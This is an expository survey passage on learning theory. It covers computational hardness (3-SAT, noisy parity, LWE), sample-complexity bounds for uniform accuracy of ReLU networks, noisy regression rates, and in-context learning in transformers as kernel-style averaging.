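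The NP-hardness theorems rule out efficient algorithms only if P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. Some results rest on a stronger conjecture about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. This conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is that for some fixed $c>0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time at least $2^{cn}$.

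In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm that runs in time $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, up to a polynomial factor. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an independent refutation. Both have computer-checked proofs. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow points out that the consequences of the hypothesis have lost their support but may still be true.

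Goel and colleagues' proof that fitting one ReLU neuron is NP-hard still holds. Their paper also gives lower bounds on the time needed for approximate fits. Some of these rely on a stronger variant of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that has been refuted, so they now need a new justification. The refutation doesn't affect the statistical query bound, and P versus NP is still open, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026).

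The hardness of noisy parity is assumed separately from the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) states the usual assumption, that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm recovers a random subset with constant probability for all large $d$. The Blum-Kalai-Wasserman algorithm is consistent with this because it runs faster than exponential time but much slower than polynomial time. If the assumption is true, no efficient training procedure can learn parities from flipped labels, even though suitable networks exist and the data are sufficient.

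The new 3-SAT algorithm doesn't obviously speed up learning parity from flipped labels. Fortnow explains that it doesn't help with problems such as Subset Sum, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The same happens with parity, where the standard translation adds a variable for almost every addition, about 12,000 for 250 samples of the 100-bit problem, and the algorithm's running time depends on all of them.

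The evidence for the assumption is mostly that nobody has found a fast algorithm. Aggarwal and colleagues report that worst-case versions of noisy parity are NP-hard at large enough noise rates, but the evidence that the random version is hard is much weaker. Their result covers noise rates that shrink as $d$ grows. It relies on the joint hardness of two decoding problems, a combination that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied independently. *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (September 2026) lists polynomial-time learning of noisy parity as an open question.

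Recent progress has been on a related problem, learning with errors (LWE), which replaces arithmetic modulo 2 with arithmetic modulo a larger number and the flips with small additive errors. Honggang Hu (2026) proves a running time of $2^{\Theta(n/\ln\ln n)}$ for $n$ unknowns in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from $n+o(n)$ Samples*. The theorem does not cover parity because its modulus grows with $n$.

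At the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced quantum algorithms for versions of learning with errors (LWE) whose equations have extra algebraic structure. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, says that they run in quasi-polynomial time ($n$ raised to a power of $\log n$) and that LWE without that structure apparently remains hard. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, adds that the attack needs structures far larger than those in deployed cryptography. The equations in noisy parity are random and have no such structure.

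## How many samples uniform accuracy needs

Learning parity from flipped labels is hard only because of the computation, whereas uniform accuracy may be hard because the samples contain too little information. *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds* (Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2021) proves that guaranteeing a uniform error of $\varepsilon$ can take about $\varepsilon^{-d}$ samples, even with exact values of $f$, unlimited computing time and a target that small networks approximate very well. The phrase "theory-to-practice gap" comes from Adcock and Dexter, who found in experiments that trained networks generally fell short of the accuracy that approximation theory allows.

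### Easy to approximate, hard to sample

The theorem concerns functions that networks approximate at a given speed $\alpha$. For every number of weights $W$, some ReLU network with at most $W$ nonzero weights must be within $W^{-\alpha}$ of $f$ everywhere. In the simplest version, no weight exceeds a fixed constant and the networks have at most $\ell$ layers of weights, which means $\ell-1$ hidden layers. A method may evaluate $f$ exactly at $N$ points of its choice and then compute anything it likes from the values. If $\ell$ is at least 3, the smallest uniform error that any method can guarantee for the whole class is essentially

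$$N^{-\beta},\qquad \beta=\frac1d\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\lfloor \ell/2\rfloor},$$

where $\lfloor \ell/2\rfloor$ is $\ell/2$ rounded down. However large $\alpha$ is, $\beta$ stays below $1/d$.

Suppose the network has five inputs, the depth limit is $\ell=3$ and the target error is $\varepsilon=0.01$. Ignoring constants, a network with 100 weights is accurate enough when $\alpha=1$, but finding one takes about $10^{20}$ samples. Faster approximation (a larger $\alpha$) reduces this number towards $10^{10}$, but never below it. Without a limit on depth, $\beta=0$, so no method can guarantee that the error shrinks as fast as $N^{-c}$ for any $c>0$.

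Smoothness classes have no such gap between approximation and sampling rates. If $f$ has $\alpha$ bounded derivatives, polynomials with $W$ coefficients reach a uniform error of about $W^{-\alpha/d}$, and methods that use $N$ exact samples reach $N^{-\alpha/d}$.

### A bump between the sample points

The proof hides a narrow bump where no sample falls. For one input, three ReLU neurons make a triangular hat $\Lambda_j$ that has height 1 at a chosen centre and falls to 0 at distance $r$. For $d$ inputs, add one hat per coordinate, subtract $d-1$ and cut the result off below 0 and above 1:

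$$g(x)=\min\Big(1,\max\Big(0,\sum_{j=1}^{d}\Lambda_j(x_j)-(d-1)\Big)\Big).$$

At the centre the hats add up to $d$, so $g=1$. If any coordinate is further than $r$ from its centre, its hat is 0, the others add up to at most $d-1$, and $g=0$. With ten inputs this takes 32 neurons, however small $r$ is. If the weights can be arbitrarily large, no number of samples guarantees a small error, because the same 32 neurons can fit a bump of full height into any gap between the sample points.

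Bounded weights limit the slope of the bump, but depth can offset much of this limit. Passing a number through $n$ parallel neurons with input and output weights of $C$ multiplies it by $C^2n$. Each further pair of layers multiplies the slope again, so $W$ weights in $\ell$ layers can produce a slope of order $W^{\lfloor \ell/2\rfloor}$.

Divide the cube into at least $2N$ equal cells, each with room for one bump. The $N$ sample points fall into at most $N$ cells, so at least half of the cells stay empty. Let $f$ be a bump of height $h$ in an empty cell. Every sample of $f$ and of $-f$ is 0, so the method returns the same function for both, and its error on one of them is at least $h$. Random sample points don't help. If the cell and the sign of the bump are random, all $N$ samples are 0 with probability at least one half. Choosing each point after seeing the earlier values doesn't help either,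 because those values are all 0 too.

The bump must also belong to the class, which limits its height $h$. Suppose that producing it takes $W$ weights. Smaller networks can output 0 everywhere, which is accurate enough for the class if $h\le W^{-\alpha}$. The bump is about as wide as a cell, $N^{-1/d}$, so its slope is about $hN^{1/d}$, which must be at most $W^{\lfloor \ell/2\rfloor}$. The highest bump that meets both conditions has $W^{-\alpha}N^{1/d}=W^{\lfloor \ell/2\rfloor}$, so $h=N^{-\beta}$ with the $\beta$ above.

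The best rate any method can reach is $N^{-\beta}$. Networks in the class with $W$ weights cannot be steeper than order $W^{\lfloor \ell/2\rfloor}$, so their values on a fine enough grid determine them almost completely. Grohs and Voigtlaender use this to show that a method reaches this rate if it returns any suitable network consistent with the grid values. They do not show how to find such a network efficiently.

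Point samples are a poor way to find a bump, because each one reveals only whether the bump covers that point. If the bump could be in any of $10^{20}$ cells, 67 yes-or-no questions of the form "is the bump in this half of the cube?" would locate it.

A single bump affects the RMS error much less than the uniform error, because it fills only about $1/N$ of the cube. For the same functions, some method reaches an RMS error of about $N^{-1/(2+2/\alpha)}$, which approaches $N^{-1/2}$ for large $\alpha$ in any dimension. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (2025) extends the analysis to general $L^p$ errors and to neural operators, which map functions to functions.

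### Depth, width and dimension

The theorem of 2021 gives rates and no actual numbers of samples. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, supplied the numbers for a simpler class, all ReLU networks of a fixed architecture. This is the situation of someone who tries to copy a network by querying it. Suppose that the network has $\ell$ layers of weights, hidden layers $3d$ neurons wide, and weights between $-c$ and $c$. Guaranteeing a uniform error of $1/1024$ then takes at least

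$$N\ge 2^d\,c^{d\ell}\,(3d)^{d(\ell-2)}$$

samples. For 15 inputs, seven layers and $c=2$, the bound is about $10^{160}$, while the network has only about 11,000 weights. Each further layer multiplies the bound by $(3dc)^d$, or about $2\times10^{29}$ in this example.

The accuracy required in this example is extreme. If all the weights equal 2, the network's output reaches about $1.7\times10^{13}$, and double-precision arithmetic cannot resolve differences of $1/1024$ between numbers of that size. The theorem is more informative for smaller weights. If the squares of the weights in each layer add up to at most 4, the slope of the network is at most 128. The theorem then requires at least $7\times10^{15}$ samples for an error of $1/1024$, which is still impractically many, but it sets no minimum for an error of 0.02. As Berner and colleagues point out, under strong limits on the weights, the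 required number of samples grows exponentially with dimension only at very small $\varepsilon$.

The paper's upper bound for the same networks is about $10^{86}$ samples. This bound relies only on the networks' Lipschitz constant, and the method behind it returns the value at a nearby grid point. The number of samples needed is between $10^{16}$ and $10^{86}$, and the paper conjectures that neither bound is the best possible.

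Berner and colleagues also trained "student" networks on exact samples of "teacher" networks with random weights, using Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent. The 8,640 runs covered one and three inputs, 40 teachers, and 100 to 100,000 samples. For each number of samples, they chose the training setting with the smallest worst-case error over the teachers. The uniform error was clearly larger than the average errors, and with one input it seemed to level off with more samples. In one run with 100 samples, the RMS error was 0.0004 and the uniform error was 0.0027, because the teacher had a spike between two samples.

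The difference was bigger for a rapidly oscillating target, $\log(\sin(50x)+2)+\sin(5x)$. A network trained on 1,000 samples of it had an average absolute error of 0.0028 and a uniform error of 0.19. These experiments confirm that narrow errors occur in practice, but their targets had only one and three inputs, too few to test the exponential dependence on dimension. The theorem guarantees only that each method fails on some network in the class. It is an open question whether methods fail on most of them.

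### Assumptions that rule out the bump

The lower bounds apply only if the class of possible targets contains the bumps. They don't apply to polynomials of one variable with degree below $N$, because exact values at $N$ points determine such a polynomial completely.

If $f$ has $s$ bounded derivatives, a bump of width $r$ can be at most about $r^s$ high, so about $\varepsilon^{-d/s}$ samples are enough for uniform accuracy $\varepsilon$. With ten inputs ($d = 10$) and ten bounded derivatives ($s = 10$), that is about $\varepsilon^{-1}$ samples.

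A Lipschitz bound alone does not help much in high dimensions. With ten inputs and Lipschitz constant 1, the cube has room for $50^{10}\approx10^{17}$ separate bumps of height 0.01, so any method with fewer samples can miss a bump and be wrong by 0.01.

Some structural assumptions remove the problem, while others help only with the average error. If $f(x)=f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_{10}(x_{10})$ and each $f_j$ has Lipschitz constant 1, a bump in one coordinate extends across the whole cube in the other nine, so it can be detected from samples along a line in that coordinate. For a uniform error of 0.1, it is enough to sample 50 values of each coordinate with the others at 0, plus the origin, which takes 501 samples.

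A tree of Lipschitz functions of two variables can produce a narrow bump in ten variables by taking minima two at a time to form $\min(\Lambda_1(x_1),\dots,\Lambda_{10}(x_{10}))$, where each $\Lambda_i$ is a narrow hat function. So the tree-structured targets of the least-squares theory need about $10^{17}$ exact samples for a uniform error of 0.01, although about $10^8$ noisy samples are enough for an RMS error of 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms.

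Berner and colleagues note that someone who knows that polynomials approximate $f$ well could fit a polynomial and then rewrite it as a network. Most of the network's weights would then be fixed in advance, which is very different from how networks are usually trained.

### Exact and noisy samples

Noise cannot make the problem easier, because anyone with exact values could add the noise. How much harder it makes the problem depends on the class. For targets with $s$ bounded derivatives, Stone's 1982 results also cover the uniform error. The best possible rate from noisy labels is

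$$\Big(\frac{\log N}{N}\Big)^{s/(2s+d)},$$

compared with $N^{-s/d}$ from exact values. For a Lipschitz target with two inputs and a million samples, that is about 0.06 against 0.001, ignoring constants.

Averaging over cells shows where the 0.06 comes from. With $\sigma=1$, cells of side 0.06 hold 3,600 samples each, so the average label in a cell has a standard error of $1/60$. There are about 280 cells, and the worst of their averages is typically off by about three standard errors, or 0.05. The target can change by about 0.06 within a cell, so the noise and the cell size contribute about equally to the error. With exact values, no averaging is needed, so each sample can have its own cell of side 0.001.

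The logarithm appears because uniform accuracy requires controlling the worst cell as well as the typical one. In this example the best RMS error is 0.03, so requiring uniform accuracy only doubles the error. The huge number of samples required in the theorem of Grohs and Voigtlaender therefore comes from the class of targets as well as from the choice of error. Noise multiplies the number of samples by about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ times a logarithm, so an error of 0.01 takes about 10,000 exact samples or about two billion noisy ones.

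Stone's formula holds for a fixed noise level, with constants that depend on $\sigma$ in an unspecified way. Letting $\sigma$ shrink to 0 in it therefore does not recover the rate for exact samples. DeVore, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Recovery Meets Minimax Estimation*, found one formula that covers both cases, with constants that do not depend on $\sigma$ or $N$. They prove it in detail for errors averaged over inputs, and state the version for the uniform error in a closing remark:

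$$N^{-s/d}+\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\log\frac{N}{\sigma^2}\Big)^{s/(2s+d)} .$$

For a Lipschitz target with two inputs, a million samples and all constants set to 1, the formula gives these values.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Uniform error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 0 | 0.001 |

Apart from the logarithm, the two terms are equal when $\sigma=N^{-s/d}$. Noise therefore begins to matter when it is about as large as the error that would remain with exact samples. Above that level, reducing the noise tenfold lowers the error about as much as taking a hundred times more samples.

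The first term of the formula comes from a bump that fits between the sample points. The second comes from bumps too small to detect through the noise, even when samples land on them, as in the lower limit on the mean-square error. A bump of height $h$ is about $h^{1/s}$ wide and covers about $Nh^{d/s}$ samples. The average of those samples has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{Nh^{d/s}}$, which equals $h$ when $h=(\sigma^2/N)^{s/(2s+d)}$. The proof fills the cube with such bumps, each pointing up or down, and shows that no method can tell enough of the combinations apart.

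DeVore and colleagues reach the averaged rate by fitting polynomials on small cubes and discarding the coefficients that are too small to distinguish from noise. This method is not a neural network, so whether a trained network can reach the same rate is a separate question.

### Training on the worst nearby input

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows that the uniform error of ReLU networks fitted by least squares suffers from the curse of dimensionality, which classical methods such as splines and wavelets typically avoid. The explicit algorithm of Kratsios and colleagues also lacks a uniform guarantee.

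Imaizumi proved that a form of adversarial training can reach Stone's uniform rate. People developed adversarial training to protect networks against tiny changes in the input that alter the output drastically. In place of the error at each training input, it uses the worst error within a distance $r$ of it:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{|x'-X_i|\le r}\big(Y_i-g(x')\big)^2 .$$

Because the loss uses the maximum error within $r$ of each training input, even a narrow error raises the average. If a network is wrong by $e$ at a single point, the maximum is at least $e$ for every training input within $r$ of that point. When the inputs cover the whole cube, these inputs make up a share of at least order $r^d$. The average of the maximum squared errors is therefore at least of order $r^de^2$, so making it small forces $e$ to be small everywhere.

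In this form, however, the method can fail even for the mean-square error, because the loss compares the label $Y_i$, observed at $X_i$, with the network's output at other points nearby. With a one-dimensional input and small $r$, the largest error near $X_i$ is about $|Y_i-g(X_i)|+r\,|g'(X_i)|$, so training favours networks that are flatter than $f$. More data does not remove this bias while $r$ stays fixed. Imaizumi constructs a case in which the mean-square error stays above a fixed constant with probability at least one half, whatever the sample size and the architecture.

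The remedy is to replace $Y_i$ with an estimate $\hat Y(x')$ of $f$ at the shifted input, such as the average label of the nearest data points. With this correction and networks of suitable size, the squared uniform error is of order $N^{-2s/(2s+d)}$ up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate.

This guarantee requires training to find the global minimum of the corrected loss. More importantly, it requires the estimate $\hat Y$ to already converge to $f$ uniformly at the optimal rate. The bound on the network's squared error is never smaller than the squared error of $\hat Y$ multiplied by a constant and by $r^{-2d}$. For $r=1/8$, $r^{-2d}$ is 4,096 with two inputs and about $4\times10^{12}$ with seven. The theorem thus shows that a network can inherit uniform accuracy from a classical method without losing the rate, but not that the network improves on that method.

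In simulations with 400 to 1,600 samples and one, two or seven inputs, the corrected method reduced the uniform error steadily in nearly all cases. Least squares reduced it more slowly or not at all, and adversarial training without the correction did well on some targets and badly on others. Imaizumi measured the uniform error as the largest gap at 10,000 random points. With seven inputs, that many points would form a grid with fewer than four points per axis, so the true uniform errors may be much larger than the measured ones.

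### Smoother networks

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality* proposes smooth activation functions instead of a different loss. A Lipschitz bound already turns a small average error into a weak uniform guarantee, and bounds on higher derivatives give a stronger one. If the difference between the network and $f$ has $k$ derivatives bounded by $K$, then

$$\text{uniform error}\ \lesssim\ K^{d/(2k+d)}\,(\text{RMS error})^{2k/(2k+d)} .$$

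If we ignore constants, then with ten inputs, $K=1$ and an RMS error of 0.001, the uniform error could be as large as 0.3 when $k=1$ but is at most about 0.002 when $k=50$. A ReLU network has kinks, so it cannot benefit from $k$ above 1.

A network with a smooth activation can still have bumps. By the 1989 theorem, sigmoid networks can approximate any bump, and $K$ grows as the bump narrows. A guarantee also needs a limit on the derivatives of the trained network.

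*Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (2026) proves such a limit for the first derivative, using networks that minimise the training error plus a penalty on the size of the weights across all layers. The minimiser reaches the optimal mean-square rate up to a logarithm, and its expected Lipschitz constant stays bounded as the sample grows, even for deeper networks. The inequality above with $k=1$ then gives a weak uniform guarantee. For a Lipschitz target with two inputs and a million samples, ignoring constants and logarithms, an RMS error of 0.03 implies a uniform error of at most about 0.2, compared with Stone's 0.06. With ten inputs, the RMS error is 0.3 and the bound on the uniform error is 0.8.

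## Noisy examples in a transformer's prompt

The learning methods described so far use noisy samples to set a network's weights. A transformer can also take the samples as part of its input while its weights stay fixed. This is called in-context learning, and it happens whenever someone lists a few worked examples in a prompt before asking a language model a new question. Attention computes a weighted average over the tokens in a sequence, so it can reduce the noise by averaging the examples' labels.

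### A distance-weighted average of labels

The simplest such average is the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, which Elizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson each published in 1964. It predicts the value at a new input $x$, the query, from samples $(X_i,Y_i)$ by

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_i\,e^{-|x-X_i|^2/(2h^2)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-|x-X_i|^2/(2h^2)}} .$$

A sample's weight falls with its distance from the query, and the bandwidth $h$ sets how quickly. The weight is 1 at distance 0, about 0.61 at distance $h$ and about 0.14 at distance $2h$.

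Suppose the target is $f(x)=x$ and there are five noisy samples. With $h=0.25$ and the query $x=0.5$, the calculation is as follows.

| Input | Noisy label | Weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.135 | 5.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.607 | 24.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1 | 40.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.607 | 24.4% |
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.135 | 5.4% |

Multiplying each label by its share and adding the products gives 0.58. The true value is 0.5, so the error is 0.08, compared with 0.30 for the label at the query itself.

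With $h=0.05$ the neighbours would have almost no weight, and the estimate would be 0.80, with the noise still in it. With a very large $h$ the estimate for every query would be 0.56, the average of the labels. Averaging also causes errors when the labels are exact. At $x=0$ all the neighbours lie to the right, so with $h=0.25$ exact labels give an estimate of 0.13, although $f(0)=0$.

### Matching attention scores to kernel weights

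Hsu and Lai (2026) proved in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that a single attention layer with random, untrained weights can compute this estimator almost exactly. The samples enter through a soft prompt, a list of vectors placed before the query. Unlike word vectors, these can have any entries. Earlier theorems on what prompts can compute relied on specially chosen weights.

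With one input, the query enters the network as the list $(x,1,0,\dots,0)$ of $D$ numbers. Let $M$ be the matrix that combines the attention head's $Q$ and $K$, and let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be its first two rows. The query's score for a prompt vector $p_i$ is then

$$x\,(M_1\cdot p_i)+M_2\cdot p_i .$$

The exponent in the kernel weight expands to

$$-\frac{(x-X_i)^2}{2h^2}=-\frac{x^2}{2h^2}+x\,\frac{X_i}{h^2}-\frac{X_i^2}{2h^2}.$$

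The first term is the same for every sample and cancels, as in the theorems on attention alone. The second term is proportional to $x$ and the third does not contain $x$, just like the two parts of the attention score. The head also reads one number $v\cdot p_i$ from each prompt vector, where $v$ is a column of $V$, and that number should be the label. Each prompt vector therefore has to satisfy three linear equations:

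$$M_1\cdot p_i=\frac{X_i}{h^2},\qquad M_2\cdot p_i=-\frac{X_i^2}{2h^2},\qquad v\cdot p_i=Y_i .$$

For the third sample in the table, the right-hand sides are 8, $-2$ and 0.8. At the query $x=0.5$, the five scores are 0, 1.5, 2, 1.5 and 0, and applying the softmax to them gives the shares in the table.

With $d$ inputs, the $D$ unknown entries of each vector must satisfy $d+2$ equations. These equations have a solution whenever their $d+2$ rows of coefficients are linearly independent, and rows built from random Gaussian weights are independent with probability 1. Hsu and Lai take the shortest solution. The same argument works when the maps into and out of the attention layer are also random. The same prompt works for every query.

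One unwanted term remains, because the query also attends to itself. In the example, if its score for itself is 1 and the head reads $-2$ from it, the output changes from 0.58 to 0.25. Adding a constant $\beta$ to the right-hand side of the second equation reduces this effect. It raises the scores of all the prompt vectors equally, so their relative weights don't change. With $\beta=10$, the query changes the output by about 0.00002.

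If all inputs have length at most $R$, the gap between the network and the estimator is at most

$$\frac{C}{N e^{\beta}}\,e^{3R^2/(2h^2)}$$

for every query, where $C$ depends on the network's weights. A $\beta$ of $3R^2/(2h^2)+\ln C$ reduces this to $1/N$.

### From the estimator to the target

The gap to the estimator is therefore small in the uniform sense. The gap to the target $f$ is small only on average, and only under further assumptions:

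- The label noise is independent, has mean zero and never exceeds a fixed bound, which excludes Gaussian noise.
- The inputs and the query come uniformly from a manifold of dimension $k$ inside the $d$-dimensional input space. A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, or its counterpart in more dimensions. A sphere in ordinary space has $k=2$ and $d=3$.
- The target is Hölder continuous with exponent $s\le1$, meaning that its outputs differ by at most a constant times the distance between inputs to the power $s$. For $s=1$ this is the Lipschitz condition.

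Averaged over samples, noise and queries, the mean-square error is then at most of order

$$N^{-2s/(2s+k)}\,(\log N)^{1+3k/2}.$$

This is the minimax rate apart from the logarithm, and it depends on $k$ instead of $d$. It comes from the same balance as in the staircase of averages, with the bandwidth $h$ in place of the step width. The best $h$ is about $N^{-1/(2s+k)}$, which is 0.1 for a Lipschitz target on the unit sphere with 10,000 samples. At this bandwidth, the Gaussian weights reduce the noise as much as a plain average of 100 labels would.

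On a sphere with a million samples, $N^{-1/2}$ is 0.001 but the logarithmic factor $(\log N)^4$ is about 36,000, so the theorem gives no useful bound at that size. In Hsu and Lai's experiments on a sphere with label noise between $-1$ and 1, the prompted network's error was virtually the same as the kernel estimator's and fell roughly like $N^{-1/2}$, which suggests that the logarithmic factor comes from the proof.

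The construction needs one prompt vector for each of the $N$ samples, and for fixed weights the bound on the vectors' length grows like $N^{2/(2s+k)}$. For a Lipschitz target on a sphere, halving the RMS error takes 16 times as many vectors, each about four times as long. If only the attention weights are random, the length is of order $N^{2/(2s+k)}/\sqrt D$ plus a constant, so a larger $D$ reduces it. If the whole network is random, the length is of order $N^{2/(2s+k)}/D+\sqrt D$, so beyond a certain width the vectors become longer again.

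The theorem shows that the prompt can contain all the information about $f$. But the prompt is effectively a second set of weights, and the learning consists of solving the equations. Solving them involves no optimisation error, because they have an explicit solution. In the experiments with a fully random network, this explicit construction worked, but Adam failed to find a useful prompt. The construction needs the right bandwidth, which depends on $s$ and $k$, and these are usually unknown in practice.

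### Pretraining on many tasks

People usually put the examples themselves into a prompt, so that each token contains an input $X_i$ and its label $Y_i$. The weights must then contain the algorithm that turns examples into predictions. In the standard theoretical model, a transformer trains on $T$ random tasks, each with its own target, $N$ examples and one query. The training objective is to minimize the average squared error on the queries. The weights then stay fixed for new tasks.

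Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds*, constructed a five-layer transformer that computes the Nadaraya-Watson estimator exactly from such a prompt. The first layers compute the squared distances between the query and the examples, and the last layer's softmax turns them into weights. For the transformer that fits the training tasks best, the error bound is the kernel estimator's rate plus a term of about $N/\sqrt T$, where $N$ is the number of examples per prompt and $T$ is the number of training tasks. For Lipschitz targets on a sphere, this term becomes negligible only if $T$ grows faster than $N^3$, which for 1,000 examples per prompt means more than a billion tasks, ignoring constants. The labels in these prompts contain no noise, and they list noisy data as an open problem.

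*Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (Ching, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) allows noisy labels and any smoothness $s$. Its transformer approximates a local polynomial estimator, which fits a polynomial to the examples near the query by weighted least squares and returns the polynomial's value at the query. With a polynomial of degree 0, this is the Nadaraya-Watson estimator. A polynomial of degree 1 removes the error at the edge in the five-point example, because it fits exact labels on a straight line perfectly. The transformer's attention layers solve the least-squares problem by gradient descent within a single pass through the network, and about $\log N$ steps are enough.

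The best-fitting transformer reaches the minimax mean-square rate $N^{-2s/(2s+d)}$ if $T$ is at least of order $N^{2s/(2s+d)}\log^3N$. Its number of weights grows only like $\log N$, whereas the feedforward networks in the least-squares theory need about $N^{d/(2s+d)}$ because their weights have to store a description of $f$. The transformer gets that description from the prompt and processes every example with the same weights. However, for ten inputs and $s=1$, each transformer block in the theorem has about 109,000 weights, so the saving matters only for very large $N$.

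Finding the best-fitting transformer is usually intractable, but the guarantee also holds if training comes within order $N^{-2s/(2s+d)}$ of the smallest possible training error. Ching and colleagues don't prove that any training algorithm gets that close. One simulation used three inputs, up to 35 examples per prompt and very little noise. After training on 32 million sequences, a transformer with almost nine million weights predicted new targets more accurately than a local cubic estimator with a bandwidth chosen by cross-validation.

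### The best predictor for a mixture of tasks

A pretrained transformer can outperform a classical estimator because it has learned which targets are common. Suppose the pretraining tasks use only the targets $f(x)=x$ and $f(x)=1-x$, equally often, with Gaussian noise of $\sigma=0.5$. Given the five labels in the table, the first target is about 148 times as likely as the second. The best prediction at $x=0$ is therefore about 0.007, while the Nadaraya-Watson estimate is 0.17 and the true value is 0. But this predictor always returns a weighted average of the two lines, even if the examples come from a curve.

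Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, call this best prediction the posterior regression function. They proved that transformers can approximate it, and that a large enough transformer can learn it from enough pretraining data if training finds the best fit. Their bound on the mean-square error for new tasks is

$$4R\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\,\mathcal{E}}+2B .$$

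Here $R$ bounds the size of the targets, and $\mathcal E$ is the transformer's excess error over the ideal predictor on the pretraining tasks. $B$ is the mean-square distance between the ideal predictor and $f$ on the new tasks. The number $\chi^2$ measures how much the new tasks differ from the pretraining mixture. If they all come from a part that makes up 1% of the mixture, $1+\chi^2$ is 100. With $R=1$ and $\mathcal E=10^{-6}$, the first term of the bound is then still 0.04. If the new tasks never occur in pretraining, $\chi^2$ is infinite and the bound is useless.

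The second term, $B$, does not depend on how well the transformer was trained. For mixtures of targets with different smoothness, Ma and colleagues proved that $B$ falls at the optimal rate for each smoothness, even though the prompt doesn't include the target's smoothness. So pretraining can replace the choice of bandwidth that Hsu and Lai's construction requires.

### Classifying with 30% wrong labels

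Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) studied what a small transformer learns from training on prompts with some wrong labels in *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*. Each prompt contained 64 points, each with seven coordinates and one of three class labels, followed by a point to classify. Each class had a hidden direction that changed from prompt to prompt, and a point's true class was the one whose direction aligned best with it. With probability 0.3, a label changed to one of the two wrong classes at random. The five-layer transformer, which had attention but no feedforward layers, was about as accurate as logistic regression and a support vector machine fitted to the same examples.

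To find out how the transformer did this, Lutz and colleagues trained a second version in which every layer randomly shuffled the coordinates and class labels. This ruled out solutions that relied on particular coordinates, and the remaining weights formed a simple pattern. In each layer, every token moves towards a weighted average of the examples. Examples count more if their coordinates are similar and their labels agree, and the same weights update both the coordinates and the labels. For prompts without wrong labels, this rule, with four numbers per layer, reproduced the original transformer's predictions with an $R^2$ of about 0.9. The same pattern of weights appeared after training with 30% wrong labels.

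Random errors do limited damage because of averaging. Among 20 examples of one class, about 14 labels are correct and about three belong to each wrong class, so the correct label is still by far the most common.

### Noise in every token

In these studies only the labels are noisy. *Attention as In-Context Empirical Bayes* (Smart, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) considers a prompt without labels, in which Gaussian noise of known variance $\sigma^2$ corrupts every token. The task is to estimate the clean tokens, which are independent draws from an unknown distribution.

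The network works in two stages. In the first, each layer moves every token slightly towards a weighted average of nearby tokens. Noise spreads out the distribution of tokens, and these steps shrink it until it resembles the distribution of the clean tokens. In the second stage, each original noisy token attends to the tokens from the first stage and is replaced by their average, weighted by how likely each one is to have produced the noisy token.

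If clean tokens are single Gaussian numbers with variance 1 and the noise has variance $\sigma^2=0.25$, the noisy tokens have variance 1.25. With very many tokens, the mean-square errors are as follows.

| Method | Mean-square error |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.250 |
| First stage only | 0.211 |
| Second stage only, on the noisy tokens | 0.201 |
| Both stages | 0.200 |

No method can do better than 0.200, because the noise destroys information about each token. In this example the first stage adds almost nothing. Smart and colleagues report larger gains when the clean tokens form two clusters and the noise makes it unclear which cluster a token belongs to.

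The two-stage estimate provably converges to the best possible one, uniformly over any bounded range of noisy tokens. The proof lets the number of tokens grow to infinity first and then narrows the range over which tokens average. It gives no rate for a finite number of tokens, and the paper verifies its conditions only for Gaussian distributions. The noise variance must also be known, because noisy tokens with variance 1.25 could come from clean tokens of variance 1.2 and noise of variance 0.05, or from other combinations.

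Trained networks can also denoise in this way. In *From Softmax to Score* (NeurIPS 2025), Rosu, Carin and Cheng trained six-layer transformers on groups of noisy images of handwritten digits, with noise about as strong as the variation in the images themselves. The error on new images fell as the context included more noisy images.

### What nobody has proved about language models

None of these theorems applies directly to a large language model that reads noisy examples in a text prompt. Hsu and Lai's vectors can take any value, but a text prompt can use only the vectors of a finite vocabulary. Their network has one attention layer, and they leave deeper networks, feedforward layers and several heads as open questions. The pretraining theorems assume independent regression tasks and training that comes close to the best fit. Language models train on running text, where neighbouring words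 depend on each other, and Ching and colleagues leave this kind of data for future work. Smart and colleagues say they have not shown that trained transformers with several heads use their two-stage method.

The evidence that trained models compute kernel averages is suggestive for small models and weak for language models. In transformers that Shen and colleagues trained on noise-free regression tasks, the correlation between attention scores and Gaussian kernel weights averaged 0.86 with four examples and 0.67 with 32. They also sorted the scores of one attention head in GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on five sentences and found a curve that resembled a kernel. This hardly tests the claim, because any list of positive scores falls when sorted from highest to lowest.

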